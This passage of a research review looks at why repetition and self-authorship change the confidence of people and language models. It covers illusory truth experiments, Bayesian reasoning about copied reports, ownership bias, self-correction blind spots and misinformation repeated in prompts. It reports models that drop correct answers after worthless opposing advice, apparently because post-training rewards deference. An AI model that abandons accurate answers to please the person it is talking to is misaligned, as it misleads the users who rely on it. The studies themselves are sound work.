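"Independent" means that, once we know whether the claim is true, knowing one source's report doesn't help us predict another's, so we can multiply the three likelihood ratios. Copies are not independent, because a copy matches the original whether or not the claim is true. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and three copies of one report leave the probability at 0.21.

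Often a listener doesn't know whether reports are copies. Suppose there is an even chance that all three come from one original and an even chance that they are independent. The probability of hearing three supporting reports is then:

- if the claim is true: 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.70³ ≈ 0.522
- if the claim is false: 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.30³ ≈ 0.164

The likelihood ratio is 0.522 / 0.164 ≈ 3.19, which brings the odds to about 0.354 and the probability to about 0.26. This is much closer to the answer for copies (0.21) than to the answer for independent reports (0.59), because agreement is itself a sign of copying. Copies always agree, but three independent sources would all support this claim only about 6% of the time. Hearing three supporting reports therefore raises the chance that they are copies from 50% to about 85%.

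The likelihood ratio also depends on how reliable the source is. A source that is right half the time has a ratio of 1, so its reports should not change the probability. If a source is right only 30% of the time, the ratio is 0.30 / 0.70, and one report should lower the probability from 0.10 to about 0.045. Further independent reports from such sources should lower it more.

### Whether people respond to the reliability of the source

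Orchinik, Rand and Bhui (2024) built a formal model on similar reasoning. In their model, it is rational to believe repeated statements more when the source is credible but sometimes makes errors. When most of what a source says is false, the effect of repetition should shrink or reverse.

*The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* tested this in a preregistered online experiment with 4,947 people. Participants saw 16 news headlines over three rounds and said whether they would like, comment on or share them. In one group, 12 of the 16 headlines were true; in the other group, 12 were false. Participants then rated how much they believed each of 18 headlines on a 100-point scale. Six of these were repeats, three true and three false in both groups, so the groups differed only in the other headlines they had seen alongside the repeated ones.

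Orchinik and colleagues found that repetition raised belief by 2.0 points, and that this effect was 1.5 points smaller in the group that saw mostly false headlines. Most people in that group showed no illusory truth effect, and some lowered their belief in repeated headlines. The difference between the groups is good evidence that people take the surrounding falsehoods into account. The individual results are weaker evidence, because with an effect this small and only six repeated headlines per person, random variation alone would leave many people with no visible effect.

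A companion experiment, *Repetition Does Not Increase Belief in Claims From Distrusted Politicians*, showed 2,484 American partisans real claims by Donald Trump and Joe Biden, and repeated a random selection of them. Repetition did not increase belief when participants distrusted the politician. *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True* (Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman, 2020) found in three experiments that the truth effect was more than twice as large when the instructions did not warn people to expect falsehoods. The warning still made a difference three to six days later.

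Other experiments found much less sensitivity. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, had 527 people read 60 statements about fictional products. For one group, labels marked 60% of the statements as advertising and 20% as the results of scientific studies. For the other group, the shares were reversed. Participants then rated repeated and new statements from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true). Repeated statements got higher ratings, and the size of the effect did not differ detectably between the groups. Whether a statement had been labelled "Advertising" or "Study" also made no significant difference.

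These results may conflict less than they seem to. Advertisements are biased but often true, so a list of them is not a list of falsehoods. Bell and colleagues also had about a tenth as many participants, and might have missed a difference as small as 1.5 points in 100. Still, in an earlier experiment with the same kind of material, people used the share of advertising when they had to guess where a statement came from. They apparently notice how much of what they read is advertising but don't use it to judge whether a statement is true.

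*Reading is believing* (2011) is harder to reconcile with the evidence view. In five experiments, students rated statements as more valid when they had read them several times, whether or not the source was reliable. This happened even when they remembered little about the statements or where they came from. Forgetting may explain the result, since people can't discount a source they no longer remember. But they would then be trusting familiarity after forgetting what they needed to judge whether it was trustworthy.

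A more direct test compares experiencing repetition with hearing about it. If repetition is just evidence, learning that a claim has appeared before should count for about as much as having seen it before. In two preregistered experiments with 468 people, Mattavelli, Corneille and Unkelbach found a larger effect when people had read the statements before than when they were only told that the statements were repeats. The experience seems to add something beyond the information, as the fluency account would suggest. In *Experiential fluency and declarative advice jointly inform judgments of truth*, Unkelbach and Greifeneder (2018) also found that fluency affected truth judgments even when participants could see advice labelled "highly valid". This counts only mildly against the evidence view, because a careful reasoner might still give fluency a little weight beside good advice.

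### Whether people discount copies

The worked example suggests that people should respond far more to three independent reports than to three copies. *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* (Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do, using a mock social media feed about genetically modified crops, a topic chosen because most people have no firm opinion about it. Everyone first saw one post for the crops and one against, and then three batches of three posts in favour. Every post cited a different expert in the independent group, while every supporting post in the dependent group cited the same expert, though each came from a different news outlet and had different wording. After each batch, participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that the crops were a good idea.

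In the first experiment, with 132 people, agreement rose by similar amounts in both groups after the first batch. It then kept rising in the independent group but levelled off in the dependent group. The pattern was the same in a preregistered second experiment with 146 people, which used posts opposing the crops and gave stronger statistical evidence that the groups diverged.

By the standard of the worked example, the dependent group overreacted at first, because its expert had already appeared in the opening post and none of the nine later posts added a new opinion. But the participants may have thought that an expert cited in many articles must be especially credible, as people often wrote in earlier studies by some of the same researchers. That inference is reasonable if news outlets choose their experts carefully.

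The result may also overstate how well people in general notice copies. Connor Desai and colleagues excluded participants in the dependent group who picked out too many expert names in a memory test, which removed some people who had missed the repetition, though they excluded only about a tenth of participants overall. The study also used a single topic, and agreeing that the crops are a good idea is not quite the same as judging a factual claim to be true.

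Earlier experiments used fewer repetitions and mostly found that people treat copies much like independent reports. In a 2019 study by Sami Yousif and colleagues, articles about a tax policy raised readers' confidence whether they cited several experts or the same one. Xie and Hayes (2022) used a task with a clear Bayesian answer, in which participants judged from informants' reports which of two urns some balls had been drawn from. Some informants relied only on their own observations, while others also considered earlier informants' testimony. In the first two experiments, participants generally updated by about the same amount in either case. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, 78 American adults judged 60 real-world claims from mock posts. Almost all the participants moved towards the consensus, but according to Connor Desai and colleagues, only 23% consistently gave more weight to independent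 agreement.

Pillai and Fazio (2024), in *Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One*, found that independent sources did not make repetition more persuasive. In three preregistered experiments, 718 people read news headlines and later rated their truth from 1 to 6. Some headlines appeared three times in the same words and others in three versions from different news outlets. Some came from one social media user three times and others from three different users. Repetition raised belief by a similar amount in every case. Pillai and Fazio conclude that people respond to how easily they process a headline's meaning, not how many people endorse it.

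The difference in method probably matters. Connor Desai and colleagues showed one claim at a time and asked for a new rating after every third post. Pillai and Fazio mixed each repeated headline in with many others and asked how interesting it was, so participants would have had to keep track of who had shared what. People seem able to discount copies when the copying is obvious, but don't usually do so while scrolling through a feed.

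### What the view predicts for a language model

A model reading a conversation has an advantage over those participants because all the reports and their sources are still in its context window. If the model treats repetition as evidence, three features of the text should affect its confidence.

If repetition is treated as evidence, a model's confidence should depend on whether the sources are independent. In the worked example, stated confidence or P(True) should be near 0.59 after three independent reports and near 0.21 after three copies. When the prompt doesn't reveal whether the reports are independent or copied, intermediate values are reasonable. Exact wording should also matter, since three identical sentences are more likely to be copies than three descriptions in different words. Experiments that give models copied reports can test this directly.

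A source's reliability should also matter. A report from a source that the prompt describes as 90% accurate should raise confidence more than one from a source described as 60% accurate, and a report from a source described as usually wrong should lower it. Finally, repeating a claim should raise confidence less when the claim appears among mostly false statements than among mostly true ones, as in the experiment with the headlines.

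These predictions let researchers distinguish the evidence view from the fluency view by changing who made a report while keeping the claim's wording and the number of repetitions the same. The claim should then become about equally predictable in every version, so a model that relies on low perplexity would become similarly confident each time. If the model weighs evidence instead, its confidence would vary with who made the report.

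A yes/no test of whether a model accepts the claim would miss some errors. After three copies, the model would answer "no" whether its confidence was the correct 0.21 or a mistaken 0.45.

A model could partly pass these tests and still rely to some extent on ease, as people seem to. A rise in confidence after one mention doesn't show a bias either. Users presumably mention true claims more often than random false ones, so some suggestibility could be rational.

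### Where the defence stops

Treating repetition as evidence makes sense only if the repetition carries information, and sometimes the listener knows that it doesn't. If a user pastes the same sentence several times and tells the model they have done so, any rise in the model's confidence after the first copy is an error, however truthful the user is.

A model rereading its own answer is in the same position. It based the answer on its weights and the text in its context window, and it still has both. Any randomness in picking the tokens had nothing to do with whether the answer is true. Seeing "Sydney" on the page should therefore not make the model more confident that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A new calculation or argument can justify a change in confidence, because it can bring out something the model did not take into account when it first answered. Becoming more confident may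 also be excusable if someone presents the model's old answer without any sign of where it came from, since the answer then looks like a report from another source.

The evidence view can still help explain why a model's confidence rises even when the repetition doesn't justify it. A model that learned in training to treat repetition as evidence may keep doing so when it is only repeating its own claims.

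## The view that models favour answers marked as their own

A model may also be more confident in an answer because the conversation marks it as the model's own. On this view, the added confidence comes from authorship rather than familiarity, so the model should be more confident in an answer under its own name than in the same answer under somebody else's.

People show a similar tendency, called choice-supportive bias, to think better of an option after choosing it. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which people judged which of two ways a field of dots was moving, then estimated the exact direction. Their estimates leaned heavily towards the choice they had just made. A person who has forgotten the reasons for a choice may sensibly take the choice itself as a sign that the reasons were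 good, but this justification doesn't apply to a model rereading its own answer.

This view explains fewer cases than the other two. It could explain why models become more confident in answers they have written, but not why a model would accept a claim that a user keeps repeating.

### Showing a model its earlier answer

Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, 2,000 questions about the latitude of cities, each with two options (for Ban Pa Sak, 16.8 or 25.3). The model was right about three-quarters of the time. They measured token-probability confidence using the probabilities of "a" and "b" when the model gave its answer, rescaled to match the model's accuracy as closely as possible.

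A second prompt then replayed the exchange and asked for a final answer. It showed the model's first answer in half the trials and replaced it with "xx" in the other half. It also included advice attributed to another model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The experimenters invented this adviser and its advice, which agreed with the first answer, contradicted it or gave no answer ("xx" again). They tested every question in all 36 combinations of these conditions. Nobody could run this experiment on people, because they would remember their first answer, whereas a model has no memory of an answer hidden from its prompt.

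Averaged over the different kinds of advice, the model changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. It never changed a visible answer when the advice agreed or was blank. After opposing advice, it changed its answer 85.0% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 39.2% when it was visible. Some changes in the hidden condition were noise, since random token sampling could produce a different answer on the second try.

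This noise affects the confidence figures less. After allowing for the advice, confidence in the first answer was 0.21 higher when that answer was visible. The trials with blank advice give the cleanest comparison, because the prompt contained no new evidence about the city's latitude and confidence should have stayed the same. It was on average within 0.001 of the correct level when the answer was hidden, but 0.21 too high when the answer was visible.

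Seeing the first answer also raised confidence by 0.20 in Gemma 3 27B and 0.14 in GPT-4o. OpenAI does not release token probabilities for o1-preview, but that model changed its answer less often when it could see its first one (18.1% of the time, against 42.6% when it could not). These models are now old, and the size of the effect may depend on the model and the setting. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang, 2025) reports that the bias may be weaker in larger models and that it increases when models perceive themselves to be in control. Inflated confidence can also change what a model does, since Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* that models use their confidence to decide whether to answer.

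### Ruling out simpler explanations

This result could occur even if the model does not favour its own answer. Showing the answer added an extra "a" or "b" to the context, and the model might simply have repeated that letter. Kumaran and colleagues ran three further experiments to rule out explanations of this kind.

The first experiment tested whether the model was copying its earlier answer without reading the question. The model had to say which of two two-digit numbers was even, which it always got right. In some trials, the experimenters replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model changed 74.5% of these planted answers, compared with 8.8% of its real ones, so it was still reading the question. But this rules out only blind copying. Seeing an answer could still shift the model's probabilities slightly in that answer's favour, which would make no difference on a trivial question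 but a large difference on a hard one.

The second follow-up experiment tested whether models rely more on text in the context than on knowledge stored in their weights. The experimenters invented 400 cities with four-letter names and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that both the facts and the earlier answer were in the context. The model still changed its answer less often when the earlier answer was visible (17.2% of trials) than when it was hidden (33.2%). The paper's main text reports no significant difference in the size of this effect from the original experiment, but a figure caption describes the effect as significantly smaller. In either case, a preference for text in the context cannot fully explain the bias.

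In the third experiment, the first answer was labelled as coming from another language model of similar size, and the effect disappeared. The model switched to a different answer in 33.2% of trials with the first answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden, which is not a significant difference. The visible answer was still there to copy and just as familiar, so neither copying nor familiarity explains why the model stopped favouring it.

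The result also counts against the view that models treat repetition as evidence. Gemma held more firmly to its own earlier answer than to another model's independent answer. A model that weighed evidence properly would do the reverse, because only the other model's answer is evidence.

Much of the evidence for the ownership view comes from this experiment, which has two weaknesses. Kumaran and colleagues report only how often the model changed its mind, so we don't know whether the rise in confidence disappeared too. The new prompt also described the other model's accuracy as "unknown", while the original prompt gave no such warning about the model's own answer. The model may have given the answer less weight because of the warning rather than the change of author. A better prompt would describe the two models as equally accurate.

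### Too much weight on opposing advice

Favouring its own answer did not make the model stubborn. Because the prompt stated how accurate the adviser was, Kumaran and colleagues could use Bayes' rule to work out how far the advice should have moved the model's confidence. Suppose the model is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees:

- The starting odds are 0.80 / 0.20 = 4.
- The likelihood ratio for the opposing advice is 0.30 / 0.70 ≈ 0.43.
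- The new odds are about 1.71, so confidence should fall to 0.63.

The correct change is a fall of 0.17, and the model should keep its answer. When the first answer was hidden, however, the average change after opposing advice was 2.58 times the Bayesian one. Scaling the fall of 0.17 by that ratio would lower confidence to about 0.37, and the model would switch answers. The ratio was 3.40 for Gemma 3 27B and 2.44 for GPT-4o.

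Even when the adviser was right only half the time, which made its advice worthless, Gemma 3 12B switched answers more often than not unless its initial confidence was above about 0.77. When the adviser was 60% accurate, this threshold was 0.92, but it should have been 0.60.

When the adviser supported the first answer, confidence changed by a much more reasonable amount, about 1.1 times the Bayesian change. This is relevant to repetition because it shows that a model can give one supporting report roughly the right weight when it knows how reliable the source is. It doesn't show what would happen after a second or third report.

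Kumaran and colleagues suggest that post-training may make models defer too much to disagreement, because human raters reward deference. They regard this as separate from choice-supportive bias, since it also occurs when the model cannot see its first answer. The relative strength of the two effects varies. GPT-4o almost always kept a visible answer when the advice was blank, but when the advice opposed that answer, it switched in 83.8% of trials, nearly as often as when the answer was hidden (87.9%).

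### The same answer in two places

Comparing a visible answer with a hidden one changes both what the model can see and whose answer it is. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) kept the answer visible and changed only where it appeared. They put it either in the assistant's turn, which holds the model's replies in a chat, or in the user's message, and then asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct.

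The questions came from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The researchers inserted each of the four options in turn, so the models rated wrong answers as well as the ones they would have picked. The study covered six open-weight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families.

Every model was more confident in answers in the assistant's turn, on every measure. The researchers call this difference ownership bias. It averaged 0.158 for P(True), 0.181 for stated percentages, and 0.268 when the models chose among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which the researchers converted to numbers from 0 to 1. The bias also appeared, but was usually smaller, on school mathematics problems, questions about common misconceptions, and MMLU questions without listed options. In GPT-5.2, the differences on MMLU were 0.076, 0.112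 and 0.222.

The averages hide large variation between the measures. For Qwen3 30B, the difference was only 0.070 in P(True), the smallest of the six models, but 0.461 in the chosen phrase, the largest. Gemma 3 4B had the largest difference in P(True), at 0.312, but a difference of only 0.121 in stated percentages. A study that used only one measure could therefore have reached very different conclusions about which models have the bias, depending on the measure.

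One reason may be that stated confidence partly reflects a model's commitment to its answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked models to answer questions and rate their confidence, and later let them either stand by each answer or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Confidence based on answer-token probabilities generally predicted both about equally well. If stated confidence partly reflects readiness to stand by an answer, marking the answer as the model's own would plausibly raise that confidence. The rise of 0.21 for visible answers was measured from token probabilities, so it is not directly comparable with the differences in stated percentages or phrases.

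### Why this counts against familiarity

Each version contained the same question and the same answer once, so if confidence depended only on how familiar a claim was, moving the answer from one turn to another should have made no difference. Studies in which models act as judges and prefer their own writing usually compare different texts, so they can't rule out familiarity in this way.

Some wrong answers received almost no confidence when they appeared in the user's message but up to 60% when they appeared in the assistant's turn. The models would rarely have given these answers themselves, so ease and familiarity seem unlikely to explain such high confidence.

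However, perplexity depends on everything that comes before a piece of text, including the marker that shows whose turn it is, so the same answer could be more predictable in one turn than in the other. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not measure perplexity, so although their results rule out a simple effect of repeated wording, they do not rule out every effect of predictability. Their prompts asking for a percentage or a phrase also referred to "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, which may have contributed to the difference.

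Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues inserted answers that the models had not written. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that the effect is strongest for text the model actually wrote. If this is also true of factual answers, experiments with inserted answers may understate the bias in ordinary conversations. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues also found that placing text in the assistant's turn matters much more than stating who wrote it. This is hard to reconcile with the third follow-up experiment on city latitudes, in which a statement about authorship seems to have been enough to remove the effect.

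### Errors that models correct only for other people

A model could favour its own answers out of habit, without rating them as more reliable. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, inserted the same error either in a model's own reply or in the user's message, and checked whether the model went on to give the right final answer. The measure compares the two success rates:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

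If a model recovers from 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of the same errors in its own reply, its blind spot is the relative drop, 65%. The average across 14 open models was 64.5%. The models often had the knowledge to correct an error but did not use it when the error was in their own text.

Tsui traces this to post-training data. In a typical example conversation, the assistant never corrects itself with a "wait" or "no", so models have little opportunity to learn to do so. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without retraining. This suggests that the models were following a pattern in which assistants carry on from what they have said.

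Tsui measured whether the models corrected errors, not how confident they were, so the result doesn't show that the models judged their own errors to be true. The experiment also can't separate the effect of authorship from the effect of position. When the error was in the model's own reply, the model had to continue that reply, but when the error was in the user's message, it started a new one. Tsui therefore claims only an effect of conversational role.

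### The effect of post-training and of the chat format

Chat models are often less well calibrated than the base models they come from. Post-training may change their probabilities, or the chat format, with its separate user and assistant turns, may change how they respond. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated these explanations by also running the post-trained models on plain text without the chat format.

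The first test used the probabilities of the answer letters. Averaged over the six models, the expected calibration error was 0.062 for the base models, 0.193 for the post-trained models without the chat format, and 0.220 with it. Post-training added 0.131 and the chat format only 0.027. Accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points with post-training and a further 1.1 with the chat format, so a loss of knowledge does not explain the worse calibration.

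Ownership bias can't explain even the smaller of these increases. The researchers took these probabilities at the moment when the model was about to answer, so there was not yet any answer for it to favour. Ownership can only matter when the model looks back at an answer that is already there. For that case, the average calibration errors were:

| Model and prompt | P(True) | Stated percentage | Chosen phrase |
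|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no chat format | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |
| Post-trained model, no chat format | 0.272 | 0.548 | 0.453 |
| Post-trained model, answer in the assistant's turn | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |
| Post-trained model, answer in the user's message | 0.190 | 0.429 | 0.240 |

The errors are large partly because the models rated all four options, three of which were always wrong. Here too, post-training raises the error more than moving to the usual chat format does, with the answer in the assistant's turn. With P(True), for example, post-training raises the error by 0.176, and moving to the chat format adds another 0.016.

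These figures don't show whether post-training also creates the ownership bias, because the researchers ran the base models without separate turns and so had no ownership difference to measure. Something similar may exist before post-training, since Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, found that a yes/no answer inserted as the model's own shifts its answers to related questions in base models as well.

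### More trust in itself or less in the user

The difference between the assistant and user turns could arise because a model is overconfident in its own answers, or because it lowers its confidence in answers that appear in a user's message. Distinguishing these explanations requires a neutral case in which the answer is attributed to nobody.

When the post-trained models are run without the chat format, the prompt is close to neutral, since it contains the answer but no turns. With P(True), moving the answer from this prompt into the assistant's turn raised the average calibration error by 0.016, while moving it into the user's message lowered the error by 0.082. In three of the six models, the error was lower in the assistant's turn than in the neutral prompt. With percentages and phrases, too, most of the difference came from moving the answer into the user's message. The models were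 mostly overconfident, so a lower error probably means lower confidence. This suggests that the bias arises mostly because models are less confident in answers in a user's message.

The baseline isn't perfect, because post-trained models are built for the chat format and may behave oddly without it. The experiment on city latitudes also suggests the opposite. In its neutral case, the answer was hidden and the model's confidence was almost exactly right. Showing the model its own answer made its confidence too high. Both results could be true, because a model may become more confident when it sees that it has already answered, and may also check an answer more carefully when someone else provides it.

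Another experiment with a neutral case supports the idea that models place extra trust in their own work. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly and showed it an argument for a wrong option, which the same model had written earlier on instruction. Some prompts left the argument anonymous, and others told the model that it had produced the reasoning itself when asked the same question. On average, seven models abandoned their correct answer 48.7% of the time after an anonymous argument and 55.7% after one labelled as their own. The increase ranged from 0.5 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B, which nearly always abandoned its answer even when the argument was anonymous, to 18.7 in Qwen3.5 4B.

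Here, labelling a different conclusion as the model's own led it to drop its answer, so ownership bias doesn't always favour the answer a model gave first. But the label may have worked partly as evidence, because it implied that the model had reached a different conclusion on another occasion. If true, that would be a fair reason for doubt. Nikeghbal and colleagues counted changed answers but did not measure confidence.

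Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues argue that their results rule out sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users, as the main influence on confidence, because a sycophantic model would have rated the user's answers higher. This is true of their prompts, but the user in those prompts only supplied a question "with answer" and never claimed to believe the answer. A user who insisted on an answer could get a very different response.

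### Presenting the answer as the user's

Given the difference between turns, a developer may get better confidence estimates by opening a new prompt after the model has answered, putting the question and answer together in the user's message, and asking how likely the answer is to be correct. This needs no retraining or access to the model's weights, although P(True) still requires token probabilities.

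For the six open models on MMLU, this reduced the average calibration error by 0.098 for P(True), 0.179 for percentages and 0.261 for phrases. With phrases, the post-trained models became better calibrated than the base models (0.240 against 0.340). With P(True), they recovered only about half of the calibration they had lost through post-training and the chat format. The Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), also improved on all three measures.

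Part of the calibration gain comes simply from lower ratings, since subtracting a fixed amount from every rating would also help an overconfident model. But lower confidence is not always enough. For Qwen3 4B, moving the answer to the user's message reduced average P(True) by 0.164 but barely changed calibration error (0.214 to 0.212). Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found no clear difference between correct and incorrect answers in how the models' confidence varied across the two turns. A developer therefore needs to check whether the method separates right answers from wrong ones, as well as whether it lowers average confidence.

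The gain also depends on the task. On school mathematics problems, it was close to zero for Qwen3 30B and Gemma 3 27B. For GPT-5.2, the method reduced the calibration error on MMLU by 0.077 to 0.113, but the Brier score improved significantly only when the model chose among phrases.

The method also doesn't make a model good at checking its own mistakes. When Tsui presented models' naturally occurring errors as coming from outside, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, in which case the stated source would make little difference.

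## Whether repeating a claim in the prompt makes a model rate it as truer

The ownership experiments varied whose answer a model was given, but not how often the answer appeared. Other researchers have tested repetition more directly by adapting the illusory truth experiment for language models, and their results differ sharply between models.

### The first illusory truth experiment on a model

Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, ran the same experiment on 1,000 people and 1,000 simulated participants. The simulated participants were separate runs of text-davinci-003, a now obsolete version of OpenAI's GPT-3. The researchers wrote 100 statements, such as "The Slateford Aqueduct has 100 arches". Each participant rated 32 statements in a first round and 32 in a second, 16 of which were repeats from the first. Each rating was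 a score from 1 to 6 for how true, interesting, cheerful or important the statement was. Because the model had no memory between prompts, the second prompt began with the first-round statements and the model's ratings of them.

Both the model and people rated repeated statements as truer when they had rated them on something other than truth in the first round. For a statement in the middle of the scale, the estimated rise was 0.54 points for the model and 0.26 for people. Repetition had no detectable effect on ratings of interest, cheerfulness or importance for either the model or people.

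The rise disappeared, again in both groups, when participants had already rated the statement's truth in the first round. The model may have repeated its earlier truth rating, which was in the prompt. But the statement had appeared equally often in both conditions, so familiarity alone should have raised the rating in both. This is only weak evidence against a simple fluency account, because the confidence interval for the second condition, −0.36 to 0.44, doesn't rule out a moderate rise.

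### One claim in five news feeds

Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, gave the same 100 statements to four newer models: Gemma 3 4B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-5-nano. They told each model to act as a social media user and showed it five news feeds of four posts each. One statement appeared in every feed, and 15 others once each. The model chose whether to share, comment on or ignore each post. Then, in the same conversation, it rated the repeated statement and three it had not seen from 1 to 7.

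Each run asked for one kind of rating: truth, importance, interest or cheerfulness. For each statement, the researchers made 10 versions of the feeds with different filler posts and ran every version three times. They tested the three open models at two temperatures (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks tokens) and GPT-5-nano at one. This produced 336,000 ratings.

Truth ratings alone could not have distinguished an illusory truth effect from a mere exposure effect. If repetition raises a model's ratings of truth, importance, interest and cheerfulness by about one point each, the model is probably giving higher numbers to anything familiar. A larger rise for truth than for the other ratings is better evidence of an illusory truth effect.

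The average differences between repeated and unseen statements were:

| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Cheerfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Bouleimen and colleagues interpret Gemma's results as an illusory truth effect, because repetition raised its truth ratings more than its other ratings. They interpret Qwen's results as a mere exposure effect, because repetition raised all its ratings, especially importance. Llama rated repeated statements as slightly truer but less important, interesting and cheerful. GPT-5-nano's truth ratings did not change, but it rated repeated statements as less interesting.

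Gemma and Qwen may differ less than these labels suggest. Repetition raised truth ratings by about one point in both. Qwen's increase was also far from uniform across the three ratings, since truth rose about twice as much as interest and more than twice as much as cheerfulness.

### How the effect depends on the starting rating

For each statement, Bouleimen and colleagues also compared the average rating when unseen, r, with the average rating when repeated, r′. They fitted a line that Griffin and colleagues had used in a similar form:

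r′ = r + offset + (r − 4) × tilt

The offset is the predicted change for a statement with an unseen rating of 4, the middle of the scale. The tilt is the amount added to that change for each extra point of unseen rating. For example, if the offset were 0.5 and the tilt were −0.2, an unseen rating of 2 would become 2 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 2.9, and a rating of 6 would become 6 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 6.1. The gap between the two statements would shrink from 4 points to 3.2, so the model's ratings would separate plausible statements from implausible ones less clearly.

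The tilt for truth was negative in all three models whose truth ratings rose. At the higher temperature it was −0.15 in Llama, −0.23 in Qwen and −0.37 in Gemma. The top of the scale limits how far high ratings can rise, but the results barely changed when the researchers left out statements with unseen ratings above 6.

The offsets also cast doubt on the idea that repetition has a special effect on Gemma's truth ratings. For a statement in the middle of the scale, the predicted rise at the higher temperature was 0.87 points for truth and 0.88 for importance. At the lower temperature it was 0.92 and 0.82, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. Gemma rated unseen statements higher for importance than for truth, and repetition raised high ratings less, which may explain much of the larger average rise for truth.

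### Other influences on the ratings

The surrounding posts had a large influence on the ratings. Differences between the simulated feeds accounted for 25.3% of the variation and differences between statements for 24.3%, while repetition, the choice of model and the kind of rating together explained only 6.4%. Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that the feed affects ratings about as strongly as the statement itself, though their design doesn't show which features of the feed matter. The models gave practically identical ratings when they received the same prompt again, so randomness in picking tokens doesn't explain the differences between feeds. It also follows that the 336,000 ratings contain much less information than the same number of independent ratings would.

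Even if repetition raised only truth ratings, we could not tell whether a model relies on fluency or treats repetition as evidence, since either would raise them. Treating repetition as evidence could also raise importance ratings, because a claim that appears in every feed is presumably attracting attention. However, about 65 of the 100 statements were false, so a model that recognised this would have had little reason to trust the posts.

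Sharing a claim could also have raised the model's rating of it. The instructions required the model to share or comment on at least one post in each feed. In a sample conversation, the model shared the repeated claim (that a few women see extra colours) three times and later rated its truth as 5, possibly to stay consistent with its earlier endorsement. A version in which the model only reads the posts would rule this out.

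### From one copy to ten

Both experiments compared statements that the model had seen with statements that it had not. They therefore don't show whether a second or fifth mention adds anything to the first. Fastowski and Kasneci (2024), in *Understanding Knowledge Drift in LLMs through Misinformation*, did vary the number of copies, using four models that are now old. They chose trivia questions that each model could answer and put a false statement before the question up to ten times. Before asking who directed *2001: A Space Odyssey*, for example, the prompt stated that Alfred Hitchcock did. The share of correct answers fell as follows:

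| Copies of the false statement | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 98.2% | 100.0% | 82.9% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 78.1% | 51.6% | 35.9% |
| 2 | 75.9% | 64.2% | 35.2% | 23.1% |
| 5 | 71.0% | 59.2% | 28.7% | 18.2% |
| 10 | 68.7% | 57.8% | 26.5% | 15.8% |

In Mistral and Llama, the first copy caused most of the drop in accuracy, as expected from anchoring. In GPT-4o, the second copy reduced accuracy more than the first, although it contained no new information. In every model, going from five copies to ten made little difference. Bouleimen and colleagues describe GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 as resilient in this experiment, but both models lost a large share of their correct answers.

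Fastowski and Kasneci also measured uncertainty from the probabilities of the answer tokens. False information could raise this uncertainty, by as much as 56.6% for wrong answers. Repeating the same falsehood then lowered the uncertainty of wrong answers, while that of right answers levelled off. High uncertainty might therefore help detect when a single false statement has misled a model, but it is a poor warning sign when the statement appears many times.

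These figures show which answers the models gave, not whether they rated the false statement as true. A model may name Hitchcock because it treats the question as a request for an answer based on the prompt. When the researchers asked for a "true and exact" answer instead of just an exact one, GPT-4o still got 81.0% right after ten copies.

Repetition over several turns has had less careful study. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tried to persuade six models to change their yes/no answers over four turns, using repetition and appeals to logic, credibility and emotion. GPT-4o-mini moved from a right answer to a wrong one on 16% of general-knowledge questions, and Llama 3.2 3B on about 96%. These figures average the four methods, so they don't show the effect of repetition alone. The study also found that asking models to state their confidence made them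 change their answers sooner, which suggests that measuring confidence repeatedly during a conversation can change the result.

### Direct effects on the model's calculation

A simpler explanation for some of these results is that repeated text may change the model's calculation directly, without anything like a judgment about familiarity or evidence. Language models draw information from earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention, which gives each of those tokens a weight. The weights add up to one, so extra copies of a claim can take weight away from the question.

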